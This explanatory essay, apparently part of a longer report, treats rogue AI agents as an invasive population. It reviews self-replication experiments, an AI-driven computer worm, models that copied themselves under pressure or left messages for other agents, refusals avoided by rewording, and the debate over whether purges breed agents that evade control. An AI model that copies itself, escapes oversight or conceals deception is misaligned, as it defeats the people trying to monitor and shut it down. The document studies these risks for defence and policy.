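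The main difference between computing and the food that invasive species live on is that someone owns the computers, charges for their use and can shut them off. Nobody measures the grain that falls behind a barn, and a farmer has no quick way to stop the mice that eat it. A cloud company can measure each customer's use to the minute and close an account from anywhere in the world. It can also close thousands of accounts at once, whereas people trying to clear a city of rats have to reach every building.

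Agents also have no habitat independent of people, such as the New Zealand forests where black rats live. The German cockroach has none either. Every agent needs working computers and a power supply, and for now people build and maintain both.

A population that depends completely on human infrastructure isn't necessarily easy to remove. German cockroaches are hard to starve out partly because no one person controls all the buildings they live in. People could in theory remove every rogue agent by switching off the world's data centres, but they would lose everything else those data centres do. A realistic campaign would have to tell the agents apart from legitimate customers, and OpenAI's experience in July shows that this can be slow even inside one company.

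How hard agents would be to remove therefore depends on what they live on. Those that relied on stolen keys and exposed machines might decline sharply if the owners of those keys and machines secured them better, as corncockle did when farmers began sowing clean seed. Agents that used a closed model would need one company to keep serving them. The hardest to remove would probably be agents that ran open weights on rented machines and paid with money they had earned. Their suppliers would have no losses to notice, and cloud companies would have a financial reason to let the agents stay.

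## Copying speed and versatility in AI agents

Rogue agents could last only if they replaced the copies they lost, as rats breed to replace those that people poison. Several teams have tested whether AI models can copy themselves from one computer to another. Some models can, at least when researchers tell them to and make the task fairly easy.

### What the replication tests found

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2025) reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves to computers the systems already had access to.

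In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, instructed agents to break into a second server and then set up a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. The table shows the results for the newer models, with and without the runs in which a model refused the task.

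| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81 percent | 72 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33 percent | 15 percent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33 percent | 27 percent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19 percent | 7 percent |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13 percent | 13 percent |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 percent | 0 percent |

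The Qwen models have open weights, and the number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT private, so the Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model instead. Their results show that they could install a model on someone else's server, but not that they could get their own weights out of Anthropic or OpenAI.

The targets were much easier than most real servers. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack.

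Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies. They gave a single prompt to one agent on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, working copies were running on machines in the United States, Finland and India, each set up by the one before it. This was a demonstration, so it gives no success rate, but in repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate excluding refusals was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third, although the targets differed at each step.

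A group centred on the University of Toronto built a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, and used an open-weight model to choose its attacks (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines. After a week, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run.

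The researchers gave every machine at least one flaw and no active defences. Once the worm had full control of a machine, it copied itself there 88 percent of the time, though it used tools the team had built for this. In these runs, the model itself ran on a shared pool of processors. In a separate test, the worm also set up the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

These tests measured ability, and there is less evidence about whether agents would copy themselves without instructions. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. But in a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues found that over half the models they tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a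 service running.

### How long copying speed matters

Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes. In the Anthropic report *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect small models on cheap household devices to spread more slowly, taking days to double in number.

At either speed, copies would soon fill a limited supply of machines. For example, assume that 10,000 machines are exposed at the start, 100 more become exposed each day, each can run one copy, and nobody shuts any down. If one agent doubled daily, it would pass 10,000 copies in a little over 13 days and fill every exposed machine within 14. After that, it could add only 100 copies a day.

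| Doubling time | Time to reach 10,000 copies | Copies after 10 days | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 13 hours | 11,000 | 46,500 |
| One day | 13 days | 1,024 | 46,500 |
| One week | 13 weeks | 3 | 46,500 |

After a year, copying speed makes no difference, because even the slowest population has caught up with the supply of machines and can add only 100 copies a day. The Toronto worm also ran short of targets. It spread roughly linearly at first, then slowed as the number of infected machines approached the size of the network and mostly difficult machines were left.

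Copying speed matters a great deal in the first few days. Companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. By then, a single agent that doubled weekly would have become about three, which would still be easy to remove if anyone noticed them. If it doubled hourly, there would already be copies on every exposed machine.

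### When additions outpace losses

A success rate of 6 percent looks too low to sustain a population, but it could be enough if agents can keep trying. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give a simple condition for growth when agents work independently:

q > μ/κ.

Here q is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the share of existing agents lost during the time one attempt takes.

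Suppose each attempt takes an hour, each success adds one agent, and the average agent runs for ten days before someone shuts it down. Then μ is 1/240, or about 0.4 percent, and a success rate of 6 percent is about 14 times the minimum needed for growth.

However, every attempt in the Palisade tests had a suitable target. If agents found a suitable target in only one of every 1,000 attempts, the success rate would drop to 0.006 percent and the population would shrink. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world, but they did not test this.

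Cooperation could make growth depend on numbers. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the chance that a group of N agents succeeds in a joint attempt is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much extra members help. In one of their examples, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs 20 percent to grow. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4 percent, and the group can sustain itself only above about 463 agents. These figures are illustrative.

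This is an Allee effect, like the one that makes some introduced birds fail to establish themselves when people release only a few. A safety test on a small group of agents could therefore miss the danger from a large one. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of at most 16.

The same effect could make agents easier to remove than rats. Baltimore's rats bred faster after people reduced their numbers. Agents that relied on cooperation would do worse after a purge, and if the purge left them below the critical size, the rest would dwindle even if people removed no more. The July attack on Hugging Face is at least consistent with this, since it faded after many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once.

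Crawley and Tanaka assume that computing power never becomes scarce, so their model describes how an outbreak might begin but not how large it could get. Nobody has measured β for agents trying to acquire new machines.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using ecology to assess risk from AI, and illustrates the approach with three indicators derived from models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators are only as good as the models' assumptions, some of which may suit animals but not software. Applying them to rogue agents would also require data on how many there are and how quickly people shut them down, which nobody has published.

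### Could agents overshoot?

In the Ricker model, a fast-breeding population crashes because crowding takes effect late. Agents are less prone to this because a running copy needs a processor immediately, so if all the machines are in use, the next copy doesn't start.

If agents were billed late, they could keep multiplying after they had outgrown their income. In the previous section's example, agents could together earn at most $300,000 a day, enough to support 10,000 of them at $30 a day each. If 10,000 agents doubled weekly and paid only at the end of a 30-day month, they would by then number about 195,000. They would owe about $56 million and have earned at most $9 million. The cloud companies would close their accounts, and the population could fall far below the 10,000 that its income could have supported.

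Cloud companies usually limit the charges new customers can run up before paying. Unlike a blowfly, which cannot count the eggs in its cage, an agent could also look up the price and stop copying itself before it overspends.

Slow detection could have a similar effect. A few agents might attract no attention, so their numbers would grow until the losses became obvious and many owners tightened security at once. The owners would probably keep their new defences after the agents had declined, much as weasels remain numerous for a while after voles become scarce. This kind of crash seems more likely than one caused by bills, because agents can look up prices more easily than they can tell when someone is about to notice them.

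### Copies that are not running

A crash that stopped every agent would still leave the stored weights. Rats and sparrows have no equivalent of this dormant copy.

Dormant copies are cheap to keep. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive. If 1,000 people each store a copy of a model, and each has a 50 percent chance of deleting it in any given year, the chance that at least one copy is left after ten years is about 62 percent. With 10,000 people, it is over 99.9 percent.

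A stored copy of a model does nothing until a person or a running program loads it. It is therefore more like a source of new introductions than a surviving population. How often outbreaks recurred would depend on how often people restarted the model.

The weights also preserve only the model. A rogue agent's instructions, notes, accounts and access keys are stored separately. Even if someone saved those too, many of the keys would no longer work after a few years.

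In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this. Agents that did this would need to copy very little from machine to machine, as long as a public copy of the weights stayed online. Hugging Face could remove its copy, but the agents might find another elsewhere.

### Versatility at tasks

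Whether an agent is a generalist depends on the ability in question. An agent could be good at many tasks but able to run on only a few kinds of machine, much as the German cockroach eats many foods but lives in a narrow range of habitats.

Agents are quickly becoming more versatile. Air and colleagues report METR's estimate that the length of task agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year.

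The Toronto worm is a closer match to an animal's behavioural flexibility. The team gave three machines flaws that became public only after the worm's model had finished training. The worm could look up published information about the flaws, and it gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. An ordinary worm can exploit only the flaws its makers programmed it to use.

It often planned attacks better than it carried them out. Only 44 percent of all its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and about two thirds of the failures came from badly written attack code. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

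The ability to complete long tasks matters for persistence because an agent would have to spend months or years finding machines, paying for them or avoiding their owners, and replacing the ones it lost. The longest replication test lasted a week, and none of the tests required agents to earn money or avoid defenders who were looking for them.

### Versatility across machines and models

The best models can run on only a small share of the world's computers. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one 80-gigabyte processor in the Palisade tests, but the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need at least 19 of them, even when compressed.

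Smaller models can run on more machines. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They report that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps in replication but make mistakes when combining them. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

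At least for now, more capable agents can therefore run on fewer machines. A strong model would be better at finding machines but could use few of them, while a model weak enough to run on a smart oven might not manage to reach the next machine.

A model's size also makes copying easier to notice. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably look suspicious. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that current large models could not spread covertly, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. The argument is weaker for data centres that AI companies use, where Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine.

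The Toronto worm could occupy ordinary machines even though its model needed powerful hardware. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable processor, and copies on the other 28 sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. Those copies would have been useless if they had lost contact with every machine that ran the model.

Agents may also be able to switch models when they copy themselves, whereas animals can't produce offspring of a different species. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of its attempts to install a Qwen model on a new server. Its offspring would presumably do no better than Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19 percent of the time in the same test. A population founded by a strong closed model could thus continue without that model, but its members would be weaker.

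Switching to another company's paid service should be simpler in principle, because the agent's program can send the same text to a different model. The agent would still need a new account and a way to pay. None of the replication tests measured how well agents cope when their supplier cuts them off, although this ability may matter more for persistence than copying speed.

### Identical copies share weaknesses

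Hintze points out that copying a weight file produces an exact duplicate. A population of agents copied from one file would have even less variety than New Zealand's Argentine ants, which probably came from a single nest.

A weakness shared by every copy of a worm can stop an entire outbreak. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that its makers had accidentally included a kill switch, which halted the attack after seven hours. Because every copy had the same switch, nobody had to stop the spread by finding and cleaning the infected machines one by one.

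AI agents probably have shared weaknesses too, but exploiting them may be less reliable than using a kill switch. Qwen3.5-122B refused to take part in 62 percent of Palisade's first-step runs, none of the second-step runs and 78 percent of the third-step runs. Defenders who learned what prompted the refusals could perhaps trigger them in every copy. But a change of wording was often enough to avoid the refusals, and anyone with the weights can train away most of a model's tendency to refuse.

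Copies with the same weights can also behave differently, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random and each copy works with different information. In the Toronto tests, some copies broke into machines that had defeated others. The Palisade agents set up their copies in different ways, which would make it harder for defenders to recognise all of them by one sign. These differences give a population of identical models some of the protection that animals get from individual variation, though they wouldn't help against a flaw in the shared weights.

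### Old models fall behind

A copied model doesn't become more capable after release, while defenders and rival agents improve. In the Palisade tests, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, compared with 81 percent for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Qwen3.5-35B never succeeded, but its successor of the same size succeeded in 13 percent of runs. An agent that kept its original model for ten years would compete for machines with agents many generations ahead of it, and might decline as black rats did when brown rats arrived.

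Halstead and Righetti report that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the major recent attacks.

But defenders don't improve everywhere at once. When the WannaCry worm struck, a fix for the flaw it used had been available for months. An outdated agent might survive for years on machines that nobody maintains, as black rats survived in southern Europe after they vanished from the north.

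An agent could also avoid obsolescence by switching to a better model whenever a company published one for download. Its goals and methods could carry over to the new model. It would have to recognise a better model, find hardware that could run it, and pass on its instructions accurately. The Palisade agents passed on their prompts, but only over a few hours.

### Which unit would persist

As with rats, whether rogue agents lasted would depend on what one counted.

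A running instance is the most fragile unit. It ends when someone turns off its machine or closes its account, so it resembles an individual animal, or at most a small local population.

A model corresponds roughly to a genetic lineage. An open model lasts as long as anyone keeps its weights, even if no copy is running. A closed one can disappear if its developer deletes it and nobody has stolen a copy.

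A model family, such as Qwen, is closer to a species because it can continue through new versions while old ones fall out of use. But a company makes the new versions, so the family's survival depends more on whether that company stays in business than on rogue agents.

The role is likely to last longest, because different models could fill it in turn for as long as people left machines exposed or sold computing power to agents without checking who they were. In July, agents running on one OpenAI model used keys that agents running on another had left, so the role has already passed between models within one company.

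### Comparing the traits

| Trait in animals | Counterpart in AI agents | Evidence | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid reproduction | Copying onto new machines | Copies took 30 to 60 minutes on easy targets, as Air and colleagues found | Copies need no time to mature, but each needs a suitable machine at once |
| Recovery after a loss | Replacing copies that people shut down | Only models such as Crawley and Tanaka's | Dormant copies can restart after every running one has gone; agents that cooperate may recover worse from low numbers |
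| Behavioural flexibility | Versatility at tasks | The worm that Guan and colleagues built used flaws made public after its model's training | Agents can share what they learn immediately, but a stored model does not improve |
| Broad diet | Using several sources of computing and money | No replication test measured it | Suppliers can meter the computing and cut it off |
| Broad habitat | Running on varied hardware | A small model worked on eight of nine hardware types for Zhou and Freeman | Agents can change models to suit the machine |
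| Association with people | Dependence on computers and power that people maintain | Every test ran on such machines | Agents have no equivalent of the forest or the uninhabited island |
| Variation among individuals | Different instructions, information and random choices | Some copies succeeded where identical ones had failed | The weights are exact duplicates, so one flaw can affect every copy |

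## Whether imperfect control breeds hardier AI agents

If rogue agents are exact copies, those that survive one purge are no better at surviving the next. If they differed and passed on their differences, each purge might leave a population that was harder to remove. Poisons have had this effect on rats and mice, and researchers disagree about whether attempts to control AI would have it too.

### The argument that control breeds escape

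In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, asked when AI systems could begin to evolve by natural selection. Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Luc Steels is an AI researcher. Their argument about control rests on four premises:

- AI systems can copy themselves, or soon will.
- The copies differ, and they pass on some of their differences.
- Some of those differences affect how well a copy avoids people's attempts to stop it.
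- The attempts are incomplete, so some copies survive.

If all four hold, the copies best at avoiding control leave the most descendants. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to the way bacteria and pests evolve resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. It concludes that people must keep complete control over the copying of AI systems.

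Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems to copy, as a farmer decides which cows to breed. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody decides, and the systems that copy themselves best become most common. AI systems that reproduce the second way are feral.

One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' code to copy themselves. Nobody had designed them, and they were too simple to have intentions.

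They also think the breeder scenario could go wrong. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at opening gates, but AI companies select for intelligence, which might make their systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

### Poison resistance in rats and mice

Farmers began using the poison warfarin against rats around 1950. Warfarin blocks an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, so a poisoned animal bleeds to death several days later. By 1958 brown rats on a Scottish farm were surviving it, and resistant house mice turned up in Britain within a few years. In 2004 two research teams identified VKORC1, the gene for the enzyme. Small changes in this gene let the enzyme keep working when an animal eats the poison.

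Poisoning can make resistance spread quickly. Suppose one rat in 10,000 is resistant, and each round of poisoning kills 90 percent of ordinary rats but only 10 percent of resistant ones. If both kinds breed equally well between rounds, the ratio of resistant to ordinary rats rises ninefold each round. Resistant rats make up about 40 percent of the population after four rounds and about 86 percent after five.

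A weaker poison that killed 10 percent of ordinary rats and no resistant ones in each round would take 88 rounds to make resistant rats the majority. So nearly complete control can breed resistance fastest. But it can also eradicate the population if no rats are resistant, and there is about a 90 percent chance that a population of 1,000 would have no resistant rats.

Resistance often has a drawback. In the 1970s, researchers in mid-Wales estimated how well rats did on poisoned farms, giving rats with one resistant copy of the gene a score of 1. Rats with no resistant copies scored 0.68. Rats with two scored only 0.37, because two copies greatly increase a rat's need for vitamin K. At those values, resistant copies would settle at about a third of all copies of the gene, and about 56 percent of rats would carry at least one.

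Resistance has since become very common in Britain. In surveys from around 2020, roughly three quarters of the rats and over nine in ten of the house mice tested carried at least one resistance mutation. Pest controllers supplied many of the samples, so the surveys may overrepresent places where poison was failing.

House mice also acquired resistance from another species. Song and colleagues reported in 2011 that some European house mice carry a version of the gene VKORC1 that came from the Algerian mouse, which lives in south-western Europe and North Africa. The two species rarely interbreed successfully, and their male hybrids are sterile, but a few hybrid females evidently passed this version on. The team found it in most of the house mice they sampled in Spain and in about a third of those in Germany, where Algerian mice don't live. It had evolved in Algerian mice long before anyone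 used warfarin, but became useful to house mice only when people began poisoning them.

This is good evidence that incomplete control can breed resistance, but the resistance is specific to the method. A rat with an altered VKORC1 gene is no better at avoiding traps or living without rubbish. Chemists developed stronger poisons in the 1970s, and one of them, brodifacoum, kills most warfarin-resistant rats. Many successful island eradications relied on it.

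For imperfect control to breed hardier survivors, they must also have survived because of something they can pass on. In Salvador, many rats escaped poison because nobody was home when the pest-control staff visited, so their young would inherit no protection. The same would be true of a rogue agent that survived because its machine's owner was on holiday.

### Do agents pass on what helped them survive?

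An agent's weights are a poor source of useful variation. Hintze tested this with tiny language models of about 10,000 weights. Each model wrote a program that copied the model's weights with small random changes and contained rules for playing a simple game. Models with better rules had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations.

The models barely improved, from handling 50 percent of the game's trials correctly to an average of between 57 and 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because random changes broke the copying program. Twelve others survived because a chance change had switched mutation off, after which they made perfect copies and stopped evolving.

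Another of Hintze's experiments went much better. Each model trained its offspring from a text that included the rules of play, changing those rules but copying the rest almost exactly. The lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one processor. So small models can evolve quickly if the changes fall on a part that doesn't affect their ability to copy.

A rogue agent's written instructions are such a part, because they can change while the weights stay the same. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same model but slightly different instructions, and set them arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. A new agent replaced each one that ran out of money, using instructions that a model had rewritten from those of a successful agent. None of the agents knew the rules or received any feedback.

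| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37 to 94 percent | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for each token written | 37 to 10 percent | 309 to 160 |
| No payments; random removal | 38 to 67 percent | 310 to 383 |

The third market tested the effect of rewriting alone. Its changes were not statistically clear, but they went in the opposite direction from the second market's, so rewriting can't explain the second market's fall in accuracy. By the end, some agents there had instructions to work in silence. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the survivors descended from a single founder.

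This supports the second and third premises, since instructions varied, passed from one agent to the next and affected survival. It doesn't support the first, because the researchers' software did all the copying. No one tried to catch the agents, either.

Nobody selected for wrong answers, but agents that write less also calculate less carefully, so selecting for brevity lowered accuracy. Breeding for intelligence, which Müller worries about, could similarly change how controllable AI systems are, though the experiment doesn't show in which direction.

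If computer owners mostly noticed rogue agents that used a lot of computing, purges would favour those that used little. Such agents might be harder to find but also slower to multiply, and they would take less from each victim.

### When someone redesigns the agent

Under natural selection, rats had to wait for a useful mutation or a chance mating with another species. A person, or an agent capable enough to edit its own instructions, could find out how defenders detected earlier agents and deliberately change the behaviour that exposed them.

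Redesign requires fewer deaths than natural selection does. In the earlier calculation, resistant rats took over only because poison killed so many ordinary ones. Someone redesigning an agent could fix a weakness after losing a single copy, or after reading about the weakness, and then update all the other copies.

Unlike a rat population with no survivors, AI agents could also adapt after every running copy is shut down. A person who had stored an agent could change its instructions before starting it again.

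Improvements can also spread between unrelated agents. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) suggests that an AI system could search the internet for code it needs, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species. House mice got a resistance gene from Algerian mice, but agents could exchange methods every day.

Defenders can redesign too, and they can share what they learn. Redesign speeds up both sides, so it doesn't by itself favour the agents, but it makes the history of rat poison a poor guide to how fast agents might adapt.

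### The case that AI is domesticated

The main opposing argument predates *Evolvable AI*. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich answered Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had argued that competition between AI companies would favour selfish systems. They accept that AI systems vary, that some do better than others and that new ones inherit features from old ones. But they think that which traits spread depends on who controls the systems' reproduction.

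Dogs meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, yet people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. A dog that attacks people often dies without leaving puppies. Companies likewise decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw, and they have strong reasons to get rid of models that deceive or disobey customers. If people keep making those decisions, selfishness will usually be a disadvantage.

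Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They argue that the danger would then come from what the breeders wanted, not from blind selection adding a drive to survive at any cost.

Müller and colleagues object that this assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and hobbyists, competitors and criminals all want different things. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a common plan. Breeders with different aims are also less likely to push every lineage towards the same trait, such as power-seeking. As for intelligence, chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control.

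This is a strong reply to the claim that AI in general is becoming selfish, but a weaker one to the claim that control breeds resistance. The people who poisoned rats were intelligent and had a clear purpose, yet they still bred rats that were harder to kill, because they didn't control which rats reproduced.

Some human breeders might also want agents that evade defenders. A criminal who ran 100 agents, lost 90 of them and copied the other ten would be selecting for evasion. Boudry would call this domestication, since a person chose the survivors, and would blame the criminal for the harm. But the agents could still become harder to remove.

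Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He thinks attempts to wipe them out would then favour those best at evading control, and that eliminating them completely would probably be very hard. But he expects an arms race that neither side permanently wins, as with computer viruses, rather than the end of humanity.

### The exchange of July 2026

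In July 2026 *PNAS*, which had published *Evolvable AI*, printed a condensed version of Boudry's criticism. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their position on several grounds in *Reply to Boudry*.

They argue that breeders can judge an AI system only by its behaviour, because nobody fully understands how it works inside, and that behavioural tests will miss rare failures. This is true of some failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, 5,000 tests have about a 61 percent chance of missing the failure. If people then use the model a million times a day, it will fail dangerously about 100 times a day.

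In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance, and knew nothing about genes. The comparison is fair for ordinary traits, but breeders' mistakes were limited in scale. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. A grower could stop planting such a potato, but an escaped model might be much harder to recall.

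The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think an AI system that can deceive people could gain influence over them and eventually the ability to reproduce without their permission. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing and gain nothing from a successful lie. Developers also retrain models they catch deceiving people, so the behaviour should become rarer.

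If developers keep the models that pass a test for deception, and some models pass by hiding it, the test could favour hidden deception even if the models have no motives. Boudry and Friederich considered a similar possibility. They replied that evolution would be responsible only if deception built up gradually over many generations without the designers noticing, and that nobody had given a convincing reason to expect this. The question remains open. The OpenAI model that may have learned during training to leave messages for other agents is a possible example of unwanted behaviour spreading under a breeder's control, but the origin of that behaviour is uncertain.

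On timing, Müller and colleagues cite the tests in which AI agents copied themselves, including Palisade Research's. These results support the first premise, though Palisade had told its agents to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues concede that this copying did not result from evolution, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when experts think society could collapse, governments should act before they are certain. Boudry objects that excessive caution can also do harm, citing countries that rejected nuclear power and burned more coal and gas. But Boudry supports their proposal to ban people from releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. In practice, then, the two sides disagree mostly about how soon feral AI could appear and how much damage it could do.

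### Computer worms as a test

Boudry calls computer viruses the closest thing we have to feral AI. Defenders have fought them for decades, and no virus has taken over the internet. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, is a useful test of this comparison because security researchers have tracked it for so long.

The Conficker worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, so it depended heavily on people who hadn't installed the update. Infected computers looked for new commands at 250 web addresses a day, which the worm generated by a fixed rule. Defenders worked out the rule and began registering the addresses first. Within weeks, the worm's makers released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. Security companies and internet registries around the world worked together to block most of them.

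| Date | Estimated infections |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | About 9 million computers |
| October 2009 | About 7 million internet addresses |
| About 2015 | Nearly 1 million computers |
| 2019 | About 500,000 computers |

These figures come from different methods. Several computers can share one internet address, and one computer can use several. If the figures are roughly comparable, infections halved about every two years until 2015 and then took about four years to halve again. The computers still infected were probably those that nobody maintained.

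The 2015 figure comes from Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten, who also compared how quickly countries had cleaned up their computers. They found no visible benefit from national centres set up to help people with the cleanup.

Conficker supports Boudry's view that a widespread infection need not end in catastrophe. Defenders largely stopped its makers from using it, and the makers eventually abandoned it. But it also shows that software can last a long time with no one maintaining it, since hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected more than ten years after the fix came out.

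The history of malware is much weaker evidence about how an arms race with evolving AI agents would go. Conficker became harder to control because its makers rewrote it. After they gave up, it persisted but stopped changing, so it didn't become any hardier. Some malware alters its own code to avoid detection, but Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses have no source of variation, so they can't evolve by natural selection.

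If an agent with Conficker's reach could look up new flaws, as the experimental worm from Toronto did, and change its own methods, it might keep adapting after its makers had abandoned it, which Conficker couldn't do. But the agent would need far more computing power than Conficker, which could run unnoticed on an old office computer.

In November 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, considered how governments could counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. The options included shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, and releasing other AI systems to fight it. RAND judged that existing options might not work and could do enormous damage, and it called for more planning. RAND's scenario is much worse than a few thousand agents on stolen machines, but its assessment is a reason not to rely on removing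 agents after they have spread.

### What would decide the dispute

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think that the difference between breeding and an ecosystem is too vague for regulators to use. They propose checking AI systems for five properties:

- They can start new copies without a person's help.
- Prompts, memories, tools or other features persist and pass to later copies.
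- Something changes those features, such as rewriting or further training.
- Some versions do better than others, for example by earning more or avoiding detection.
- They have access to the outside world, such as cloud computing or web browsers.

Rana and Singh want developers to record how each version descends from earlier ones and to prevent systems from acquiring cloud computing by themselves. Such records would help show whether a population was evolving and whether people were choosing which versions to copy. Criminals wouldn't keep them, so investigators would have to reconstruct the descent of rogue agents from captured copies.

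All five properties could be present without control breeding resistance. Researchers could test directly whether it does by releasing agents into an isolated network and removing them with an unchanging detector. In one set of runs, new copies would inherit slightly altered instructions from their parents. In a second set, every copy would have the original instructions. In a third, the instructions would vary, but each new copy would get them from a randomly chosen agent, possibly one already removed.

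If the detector caught a falling share of agents only in the first set, control would be breeding resistance. If agents lasted equally well in all three sets, their survival would depend on luck or on the supply of machines, as it mostly did for the rats of Salvador. Researchers could then let the detector improve too, and see which side adapted faster. The Toronto team's experiment had no active defences, and Pilgrim and colleagues' had selection but no escape, so neither has answered the question.
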